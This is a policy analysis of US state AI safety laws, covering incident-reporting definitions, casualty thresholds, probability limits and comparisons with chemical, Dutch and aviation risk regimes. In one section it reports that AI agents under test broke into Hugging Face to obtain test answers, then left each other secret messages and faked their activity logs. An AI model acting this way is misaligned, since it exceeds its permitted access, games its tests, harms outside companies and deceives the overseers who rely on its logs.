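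Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require third-party safety auditors. In California, the committee's July amendments would have required developers to undergo annual audits from 2030, to check that they were following their own protocols, but the negotiators dropped this by September. A year later Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, which CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes as a framework for audits, a state registry of auditors and standards for their independence. Despite the headline, nothing in that description clearly obliges a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

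### Which incidents a developer must report

All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition covers four kinds of incident, and the criteria for all but the second were easier to meet in the July 2025 draft of California's law than in the final version.

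| Kind of incident | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without permission | Reportable without any harm | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm results from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Reportable | Reportable |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or financial damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
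| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Reportable | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

Stolen weights or loss of control become reportable once one person is injured, so these rules are about as sensitive to casualties as the Seveso criteria for chemical accidents, but much less sensitive to everything else. If a foreign government copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. Seveso also invites reports of instructive near misses, and the deception rule is the only part of SB 53 that works at all like that.

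California allows 15 days for these reports, the longest deadline of the three. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours, which in New York can run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, a developer in California must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. New York has the same rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 24-hour rule has no casualty figure, so a risk to one person is enough. But it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have happened already. If a developer lost control of a model that was about to hurt someone for the first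 time, the rule would apply only if the model had also deceived the developer in the required way.

A California developer's report only has to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of the model.

#### Must the actual harm exceed 50?

The second kind of incident, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", is ambiguous because a catastrophic risk is itself defined as a risk of harm above the threshold. The phrase could mean that a developer must report only when harm above the threshold has occurred, or that it must report any harm, however small, from a risk that might have produced harm above the threshold.

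Suppose a model gives expert help to a man who releases nerve gas in a station, killing 12 people and seriously injuring nobody else. The developer had assessed that such an attack could kill hundreds. Nobody stole the weights, and the model did as its user asked and did not deceive its developer, so the attack is reportable only if it falls under the second kind. Whether it does depends on how a court reads the phrase.

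The higher bar is the more natural reading. We usually say that a risk of a house burning down has materialised when the house burns down, not when a curtain is singed. The legislature was also narrowing the incident rules at the time, which supports this reading. Arnold and Llerena read the law this way and call the bar exceptionally high for a basic, low-cost report.

There are arguments for the lower bar, though. The phrase refers to "harm" without a number, even though the legislature used one elsewhere in the statute. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes, one of which is to inform the government promptly about emerging risks. If the reporting rule took effect only after 51 casualties, the government would usually already know about the incident from the news. A court would probably still choose the higher bar, but reporting the nerve gas attack would be safer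 for a developer, because wrongly withholding the report could bring a penalty.

Under either reading, the word "foreseeable" leaves another gap. If a model helps with a weapon in a way that no competent developer could have predicted, and 60 people die, the definition read literally does not cover the harm, because the risk was not foreseeable. A court might well resist that result, since it would be odd to exempt developers from reporting the most surprising disasters.

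### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first well-known test of the reporting rules came in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to get the answers to the internal test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible. Nobody was physically injured, and the financial harm was limited.

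SB 53 had been in force since January. Because no one was injured, neither its rule on model weights nor its rule on loss of control could apply, whatever else the agents had done. It was also arguable whether the incident counted as loss of control. John Lindsay, speaking for OpenAI at a legislative hearing on 10 August, said that the phrase had technical and legal meanings and that he could not yet classify the incident, according to CalMatters' transcript.

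Whether there was a reportable incident of the second kind depends on the reading. Harm to Hugging Face was far below $1 billion, so under the higher bar there was nothing to report. Under the lower bar, OpenAI would have found that harder to argue, because a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight is one of the three listed behaviours, and one did some harm to Hugging Face. OpenAI could still argue that a break-in at one company was a different and smaller risk than an attack that might cause a billion dollars of damage.

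The remaining rule concerns deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions and found doubt about each. They thought it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to finish the task. They also thought the exception for tests probably did not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception. KQED disagreed, writing that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, so Arnold and Llerena have the better reading. They thought the hardest condition to satisfy was that the incident showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the event was far from mass injury and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases risk a little.

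In September, Mission Local reported that an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring, so the case for a duty to report is stronger than it was in July. It now rests mainly on whether the incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company together without instructions, which seems like fairly good evidence that it did, though the Act doesn't specify how much more risk is "material".

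California's officials took the opposite view. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, whether anyone had submitted a report through the state's portal. Snow said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but that OpenAI's had not met SB 53's threshold. He had already said information about the recent incidents came from voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

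As far as the public record shows, OpenAI did not report the break-in under SB 53. Outsiders cannot easily check, because reports are exempt from California's public records law and the office's annual anonymised summaries do not start until 2027. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

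The amendments to two reporting rules affected this outcome far more than the change in the casualty figure from 100 to 50. The July 2025 draft used the higher figure but would probably have covered the break-in. Under that draft, loss of control was reportable if it caused financial damage of any size, and deception was reportable without proof of increased risk.

Wiener says that SB 1047 would also have covered the incident, because it could have been triggered in several ways. He wrote that bill and is running for Congress partly on his record on AI safety, so he has an interest in saying so. Still, the incident rules at the time were broader. The first RAISE Act, for example, required a report of any incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to Willkie, even if it involved no injury or deception. Developers and officials could have disputed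 the evidence, but nobody would have had to decide whether a program meant to deceive.

### Reporting without a casualty total

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't depend on the total number of casualties, so the imaginary nerve gas attack would qualify at the first death if the model's help counted as leading to it.

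The break-in at Hugging Face is less clearly reportable even there. Nobody died, and it isn't obvious that stealing test answers seriously harms property. Dropping the casualty total makes more physical accidents reportable, but not necessarily escapes by agents that do little damage. Arnold and Llerena would have developers report what is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. They would keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. Their approach would easily cover the break-in, but developers would have to judge what counts as unexpected, and a company that had seen several escapes might no longer consider another one unexpected.

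OpenAI made a more specific proposal in August, when it called on California to extend SB 53 to potential serious incidents during training and testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It would define these as conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. Like Arnold and Llerena's proposal, this doesn't require counting victims or estimating how many there might have been. It is also narrow, because an agent that disabled a water plant without taking any confidential data might not qualify.

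Snow told Bauer-Kahan that his office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated. The Act requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to change them. The department does not have to review the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds or the four kinds of incident.

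## What changes in the test when the harm has not yet happened?

After an accident, someone adds up the harm, L, and tests whether it exceeds the threshold, T (L > T).

Before an accident, L has no single value. The factory's engineers estimated anywhere from 4 to 180 casualties, depending on the day and the wind. The most they can produce is a distribution, which gives a probability for each possible amount of harm. From it they can calculate the exceedance probability, the chance that harm will be greater than T in a stated period. To turn that chance into a decision, somebody has to choose a second number, p, and check whether P(L > T) > p.

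If p is zero, the law covers every activity that could conceivably cause 51 casualties, such as driving a petrol tanker through a city, but if p is one half, it covers almost nothing.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a limit on risk needs to be stricter if it applies to a shorter period or a narrower group of scenarios, because it then covers a smaller part of the whole risk. Suppose a developer ignores any scenario with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance a year, and finds 20 separate ways its model could help harm more than 50 people, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance a year. If the developer judges them one at a time, it ignores all 20, although the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 100 a year.

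### What "foreseeable and material" leaves open

The three state AI laws fix the severity threshold T, but they describe the probability p only as "foreseeable and material" and give no time period. Developers have not set a number for p either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's law and others, repeats both adjectives. According to the framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. But the framework's sections on risk set no limit on the probability, and deciding whether a model has reached a threshold involves a "holistic judgment".

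There is a good case for leaving p to judgement, because the chance we should tolerate depends on how far the harm could exceed T and how much it would cost to prevent. A 1 in 100,000 chance of 60 casualties may justify only cheap precautions, while the same chance of six million deaths justifies expensive ones. If a statute set p at 1 in 10,000, a developer could ignore both. The word "material" lets a court treat them differently, much as judges do when deciding whether somebody took reasonable care.

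Choosing p also means settling hard moral questions. Koessler and colleagues mention how much to value a human life and future generations, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Legislators might never agree on the answers, and few would want to vote for a law that sets an acceptable chance of 51 deaths.

Releasing a model always means accepting some level of risk, so if p is left blank, the developer still has to answer these questions, and usually does so without telling anyone. Two developers could make the same estimate for similar models and reach opposite conclusions, and outsiders wouldn't know that they disagreed about p. Koessler and colleagues also argue that once companies have seen a risk estimate, they have strong incentives to decide that the risk is acceptable, and that setting a limit beforehand makes this harder. An open standard works better when it is applied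 by a judge with no stake in the outcome than by a company that wants to launch a product.

### Expected harm and exceedance probability

Suppose one AI model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing an incident that kills or seriously injures 40 people, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing one that kills or seriously injures 60. Neither can cause any other harm. Expected harm, the sum of each possible amount of harm multiplied by its probability, is 4 people a year for the first model and 0.006 for the second.

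By that measure, the first model is more than 600 times worse, but only the second can meet the statutory definition of a catastrophic risk. The second has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold of 50, while the first has no chance of doing so. The second meets the definition only if a 1 in 10,000 chance is material. If it isn't, the law requires no plan for either model.

This result makes the definition a poor guide to how much harm a model will do overall. A legislator could still defend it because other laws deal with accidents that hurt 40 people, and very large disasters can overwhelm hospitals and insurers in ways that smaller ones don't.

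Expected harm also has a weakness, because it can be the same for a small disaster and a much larger but less likely one. A 1 in 10 chance each year of harming 40 people and a 1 in a million chance each year of harming four million both have an expected harm of 4 people a year. Many of us would want much stronger precautions against the second, but expected harm alone doesn't justify the difference.

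Anterola, Ball and colleagues argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm, partly so that outsiders can compare companies that now describe their thresholds in different terms. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the average harm from a success. They count only what AI adds, then adjust for how many people can use the model.

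Anterola and colleagues assume that attackers without help from AI make 50,000 ransomware attempts on large companies a year. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, would add 10%, or 5,000 attempts. If 60% of those succeed and each success does $4 million of damage, the model would add $12 billion of expected harm a year.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that ten kinds of attack would cause $67.9 billion of harm a year in total if the public could use the model over the internet. The total doubles if anyone can download the model's weights, and falls to about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers have access. To bring it below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of their inputs are assumptions.

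They also warn that their total covers a whole year, while the $1 billion in SB 53 applies to a single incident. About $50 billion of the total comes from phishing, simple malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms, for which they estimate an average loss between $10,000 and $550,000. As with the first model in the example, hardly any of the expected harm comes from incidents large enough to meet the statutes' thresholds, though here the total is enormous.

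Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the probability that matters under the statutes, leaving aside whether all these losses count as property damage. Only two of the ten kinds of attack, disrupting critical infrastructure and compromising systems across a whole country, do more than $1 billion of damage on average. By their assumptions, the model adds about 0.0026 successful attacks of these kinds a year, or roughly a 1 in 380 chance of one. But attacks on software suppliers do $500 million of damage on average, and some could do much more. If one in ten of those passed $1 billion, the chance of an incident above the threshold would rise to about 1 in 27 a year. Expected harm would stay the same, so it isn't enough on its own to apply the statutory test.

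### Does it matter whether the figure is 50 or 100?

California halved its casualty figure during the negotiations over SB 53. We can estimate how much this changes before an event by assuming that harm follows a power law, which statisticians often use for losses where small events are common and very large ones are rare but possible. Under a power law, the probability of harm greater than x is proportional to 1/x^a, where the exponent a determines how quickly that probability falls as x grows. Halving the threshold therefore multiplies the probability of exceeding it by 2^a.

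| Exponent | Share of the exceedance probability left when T rises from 50 to 100 | Chance of passing 100, if the chance of passing 50 is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | About 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 in 4,000 |

Nobody knows the right exponent for harm from AI, or whether a power law fits at all. But if the exponent is near 1, the outcome of the test depends only on the casualty figure, T, multiplied by the probability that counts as material, p. Doubling either has the same effect. Letting a developer choose any p between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 therefore gives it as much freedom as letting it choose any T between 50 and 5,000. Legislators negotiated over a factor of two in T but let developers choose p from a much wider range.

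The estimates that a developer would compare with p are also uncertain by much more than a factor of two. Published numbers for AI-enabled catastrophe are scarce, and the uncertainty is large even for ordinary cybercrime, which has plenty of data. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also give two estimates of how often an AI-assisted attack on a large company's network succeeds. One is 60%, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The other is 8.4%, the product of estimates for each stage of an attack. The cost range spans a factor of ten and the success rates differ by a factor of seven, so together they could change a result by a factor of 70. Anterola and colleagues don't put a number on the risk of biological attacks.

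After an event, casualties no longer have to be forecast, and the difference between a threshold of 50 and one of 100 decides whether some incidents qualify. An incident with 70 casualties passes the first and fails the second. If casualties follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1, half of all incidents that harm more than 50 people harm no more than 100. California's lower threshold could therefore determine whether a developer has to report a particular disaster, even though it would change few assessments of what a model might do.

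The threshold T matters more when the possible harm has an upper limit. If the factory's tank could never hurt more than 80 people, it might meet a threshold of 50 but could not meet one of 100. Some AI risks may be limited in a similar way, such as those from a model that controls the machinery at a single plant, but the harm from a contagious pathogen or self-copying malware has no obvious limit near 50 or 100.

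Power laws also make expected harm hard to estimate. If the exponent is 1 or less, expected harm is infinite unless there is an upper limit on the harm a disaster can do. With an exponent of 0.5 and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of exceeding 50 casualties, incidents above that threshold contribute about 1 expected casualty a year if the limit is 5,000 casualties, and about 32 if it is 5 million. The estimate depends heavily on a worst case that nobody has seen, whereas the probability of exceeding 50 casualties is 1 in 1,000 under either limit.

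### Capability thresholds as a substitute

Developers can't directly measure the probability of 51 casualties, so they measure what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, at which a company applies extra safeguards. It is a proxy threshold, a measurable quantity used in place of harm that nobody can measure yet. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in company safety frameworks.

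Koessler and colleagues explain how a company could derive a capability threshold. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable, which means choosing both a severity and a probability. It then builds a risk model of how an ability could lead to the harm, and uses it to work out how capable an AI model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit without extra safeguards. Staff deciding on a release then only have to test for that level of ability. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and not how likely this was.

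A capability threshold leaves out much of what determines the probability of harm, because it covers only the model and not how many people want to attack, how good the defences are or who can use the model. OpenAI also uses evaluations as proxies for whether a model has reached a new tier of ability, which is itself a proxy for harm. As a safety margin, it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out. That is sensible, but nobody can tell from it what chance of a catastrophe OpenAI would accept.

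#### Severity figures in company frameworks

Companies are more willing to specify how severe a harm must be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main internal policy on the most serious risks, calls a harm "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. An earlier version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same dollar range but referred only to "many individuals". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI set a much lower threshold.

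| Framework | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No number; "severe scale" | No number |
| Anthropic, April 2026 (upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons) | No number; damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | No number |

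The Google DeepMind and Anthropic entries come from the threshold wording that Anterola and colleagues quote. xAI's figures apply to weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. The figure of 50 in OpenAI's Governance Framework covers only deaths, while the state laws also count serious injuries. OpenAI introduces the figure with "including", so the document may also cover injuries, but a reader who took the legal threshold from it would get the wrong one.

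One of OpenAI's two money figures is at least a hundred times the other. The company set the higher figure so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and says its safeguards also address many smaller harms. When OpenAI (2026) published the Governance Framework in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

The capability thresholds in the two documents are almost the same. For cyberattacks, the top tier in the Governance Framework repeats the "Critical" threshold in the Preparedness Framework nearly word for word, and the tier below closely follows "High". The same is true for biological and chemical weapons. Perhaps these abilities are such a rough proxy for severity that a model becomes able to contribute to 50 deaths and to thousands at about the same point, or perhaps OpenAI didn't adjust the thresholds to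 match the lower legal figure. Either way, a very large change in the severity figure made little difference to which models get stronger safeguards, which fits the arithmetic on 50 and 100.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. The best score on that criterion was 10%, which OpenAI and the AI company Magic received for partly quantifying severe harm, and Meta for hoping to quantify risks in future. Meta and xAI scored much higher, at 75% and 50%, for describing an unacceptable outcome without giving a probability.

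Most of the reviewers work at SaferAI, a group that develops methods for quantifying AI risk, which may explain why their criteria reward quantification. They also scored only what companies had written down, and a company may have probability limits that it doesn't publish. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that they assessed. OpenAI states in its newer Governance Framework that it estimates probabilities, which is some progress, but it hasn't published a limit that outsiders could compare those estimates with.

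#### Three proposals for common limits

Anterola and colleagues want a minimum standard for all companies, though any company could set stricter limits. For cyberattacks, the lowest limit would require extra safeguards once a model completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack within a fixed number of attempts and a fixed amount of computing. No model released before 2026 had done this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI had a cyber threshold and added safeguards, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. The proposed limit would have required both companies to add safeguards.

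The proposal uses a confidence interval, a range of success rates consistent with the results, which is meant to stop a single lucky attempt from deciding the outcome. A model crosses the limit when the lower end of its interval is above zero. But the proposal uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. One lucky attempt would still be enough to cross the limit, so the rule needs a minimum above zero to prevent this.

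Their second limit concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. A model would cross it by making AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. They measure progress with an index that combines many benchmark tests. They calculate that Anthropic's models were improving at about 2.7 times the earlier rate when Mythos Preview appeared, well below the limit. The method shows that progress has become faster but not that AI caused it, since a company might have bought more computing power.

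For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues propose no limit that anyone could apply yet. They would need expert estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages, such as obtaining materials and delivering a weapon, and no suitable set exists. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, on which the best models already do very well.

Neither of the two usable limits specifies a number of casualties, a sum of money or a probability of harm. Anterola and colleagues say the cyber limit would stand even if their dollar estimates changed. They use expected harm to explain why an ability matters and how strong the safeguards should be, but their trigger is a test result, which an outsider can check.

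### Can such uncertain probabilities bind anyone?

The most common objection to writing a probability, p, into a rule is that nobody can estimate it well enough. There are few past incidents to learn from, and experts do not understand well why AI systems fail. Koessler and colleagues, who favour limits on risk, accept that the difficulty of estimation is the main problem with such limits. They add that companies know most about their models while governments know most about possible attackers, so neither has all the information. A binding limit would also encourage developers to choose assumptions that produce a low enough estimate.

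Estimates for biological weapons are even harder to check. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that, as Anterola and colleagues note, there are no outcomes to test the estimates against. If a developer estimated a 1 in 20,000 chance of an attack and the limit was 1 in 10,000, a regulator who thought the true chance was 1 in 5,000 would have almost no way to prove it, so a penalty based on that disagreement would be hard to defend.

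Koessler and colleagues reply that an estimate can inform a decision without determining it. A company could use estimates to help set its capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds to decide whether to release a model. If an estimate passed the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests, before going ahead. To make manipulation harder, they suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate each step of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the final number.

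This reply seems right about uses of p that fall short of a ban. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten is a bad reason to fine a developer for being slightly over a limit. But publishing even rough estimates would usefully show if one developer accepted a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe and another only 1 in 100,000. These uses don't remove the incentive to produce low estimates, however, since a developer that must notify a regulator above some level still gains by coming in just below it.

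A rough estimate can also be enough to show which side of a limit the harm falls on, if the estimate is far from that limit. Anterola and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would add between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion of harm a year with public access, when they vary the cost of cybercrime across its whole confidence interval. That whole range is far above their $1 billion reference. With vetted customers only, the range is $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion, which is below the reference but close enough that one wrong assumption about the vetting could put the harm above it. A rule could require safeguards when the whole range is above a limit, and more evidence when the range crosses it. Legislators would still have to decide what a developer may do while it collects that evidence.

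## How have other safety regimes put severity numbers into duties of prevention?

Regulators of chemical plants, aircraft, dams and rockets set duties of prevention long before anyone regulated AI, and several of them use severity numbers. Some limit how often an accident of a given severity may happen. Others assume that the accident happens and classify the site by its consequences. Still others use a proxy threshold, such as tonnes of chlorine, instead of forecasting harm. None of these approaches quite matches the AI statutes, which set a number of casualties but describe the probability with an adjective.

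### Pairing deaths with a frequency

The closest match to the AI figure comes from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work. Its 2001 policy statement, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, proposes to treat the risk of a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE therefore fixes both the severity, T, and the probability, p. Its figure of 50 covers only deaths, while the AI statutes also count serious injuries. An accident that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would meet the AI threshold but fall well short of HSE's.

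HSE also specifies that the 1 in 5,000 limit applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical plant and storage that one company controls at one location, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. A company must therefore add up the risks from all the tanks on its site rather than compare each tank with the limit. The AI statutes don't specify what to group together, so a developer could assess risk for each model, for each kind of attack, or for all its products together.

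HSE derived the figure from a judgement about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where it had studied the danger that industrial installations posed to people living nearby. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE turned that judgement into a general criterion. It warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so applying it to AI would need a separate argument. Still, the ministers had an estimate of a real risk when they decided, whereas California gave no reason for its threshold of 50.

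HSE's limit marks the point where an activity is unacceptable despite precautions, while the severity figure in the AI statutes marks where the duty to take precautions begins. HSE sorts risks into three regions. It regards a risk in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. In the middle region, a company may go ahead if it keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which roughly means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. In the bottom region, HSE usually asks for nothing further. The duty to take precautions under HSE's scheme therefore starts far below the limit of 1 in 5,000.

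HSE calls its criteria "merely guidelines" and does not want them treated as rigid benchmarks. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's undated advice on major hazard sites, says its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk, meaning the risk of many deaths at once as opposed to the risk to any one person. Companies were to take the cheaper measures voluntarily. The number of possible deaths can still affect what a company has to spend, because HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that judgements about gross disproportion should reflect large numbers of people "being killed in one go". In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain that engineers use the criteria badly in an industry that relies widely on HSE's document.

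#### The Dutch square rule

The Netherlands has a whole line of figures where HSE has one point. For a fixed site such as a chemical plant, the "orientation value" for accidents that kill N or more people is

F(N) = 0.001 / N² per year, for N of 10 or more.

*Handreiking externe veiligheid ter verduidelijking en als handvat bij artikel 7.18* (Provincie Zuid-Holland, 2024), South Holland's guidance for officials, gives the values at 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. The row for 50 deaths follows from the formula.

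| Deaths (N or more) | Yearly frequency, F | N × F |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 1 in 2.5 million | 0.00002 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

For roads, railways, waterways and pipelines, the frequencies are ten times higher and apply to each kilometre.

If F fell in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, N × F would be the same in every row. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* describes single events anywhere on such a line as having the same inherent risk. Because the Dutch formula uses the square, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times rarer. The formula thus treats one accident that kills 100 people as worse than ten accidents that kill 10 each.

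At 50 deaths, the Dutch value is 500 times stricter than HSE's limit. Suppose the factory's solvent tank has a 1 in 2,000 chance of exploding each year, and one explosion in ten would kill 50 or more people because of the wind and the time of day. The chance of such a disaster is then 1 in 20,000 a year. That is 125 times the Dutch value but within HSE's limit, so a British inspector would only ask whether further precautions were reasonably practicable.

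However, in 1993 the responsible minister defined the Dutch figure as something for authorities to weigh when they decide whether a development is acceptable, not as a legal limit. The binding Dutch limit concerns individuals. According to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing by LPVL, a national platform of safety experts, nobody may put a home where a person who stood there unprotected all year would have more than a 1 in a million chance of dying from an accident with dangerous substances. A new planning act took effect in January 2024, and the explanatory notes to its main safety decree say that the orientation value can remain a reference but not a limit.

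In South Holland, a municipality that exceeds the value must justify doing so. If a housing plan might raise the risk above that value, someone must calculate the risk with prescribed software. The municipality must then consider other locations, lower densities, escape routes and measures at the plant itself, and describe the risk that remains. It may still approve the plan. A Californian developer's duty to publish its assessments has a similar effect, but nobody has prescribed a method of calculation. Two developers with the same evidence can therefore get very different answers.

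#### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators describe severity in words and put a number only on frequency. For large passenger aircraft, US and European rules require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance interprets as a chance of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Catastrophic means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, so the same figure applies to a plane with 50 seats and one with 500. The guidance allows about one in 10 million for "hazardous" failures and one in 100,000 for "major" ones.

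Regulators reached one in a billion by dividing up a total accident rate. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or about one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allotted each one a hundredth of that rate. This lets a manufacturer judge failures one at a time while still accounting for their combined risk, which an AI developer overlooks if it dismisses 20 small risks separately.

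No airline flies enough hours to observe a rate of one in a billion hours, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if the pumps share a fuel line, this calculation greatly understates the risk. As a safeguard, the rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability.

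### Do these limits give consistent answers?

Engineers usually show such risks on an FN-curve, a graph of how often accidents kill N or more people for each value of N. The Dutch formula is a straight line on this graph, and a site complies if its curve never rises above that line. Evans and Verlander (1997) objected in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that this kind of test can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions.

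It can be unreasonable because the result depends only on the worst point of the curve. Suppose the limit is 1/N a year, which is far too high for real life but keeps the arithmetic simple. A plant with 0.11 accidents a year, each killing 10 people, fails because it exceeds the limit of 0.1. It kills 1.1 people a year on average. Another plant has accidents that kill 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people, at yearly rates of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001. It passes because its curve never rises above the limit, but it kills 3.7 people a year on average.

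Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate inconsistency with the same limit, 1/N. One system has 0.1 accidents a year that each kill 10 people, and another has 0.01 a year that each kill 100. Both are exactly at the limit. If an authority assesses them together, it should double the limit to 2/N because there are two systems. Accidents that kill at least 10 people then have a combined frequency of 0.11 a year, which is 55% of the limit of 0.2. If both frequencies were 50% higher, each system would fail alone but the pair would still pass.

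If the limit stays at 1/N, the pair fails, at 0.11 against a limit of 0.1, although each system passes alone. Either way, a company can change the verdict by changing what it submits as a single system.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. If disutility is the number of deaths, each system in the example causes one expected death a year and the pair causes two, however the regulator groups them. A regulator who thinks large disasters are disproportionately bad can give them extra weight and still add the results.

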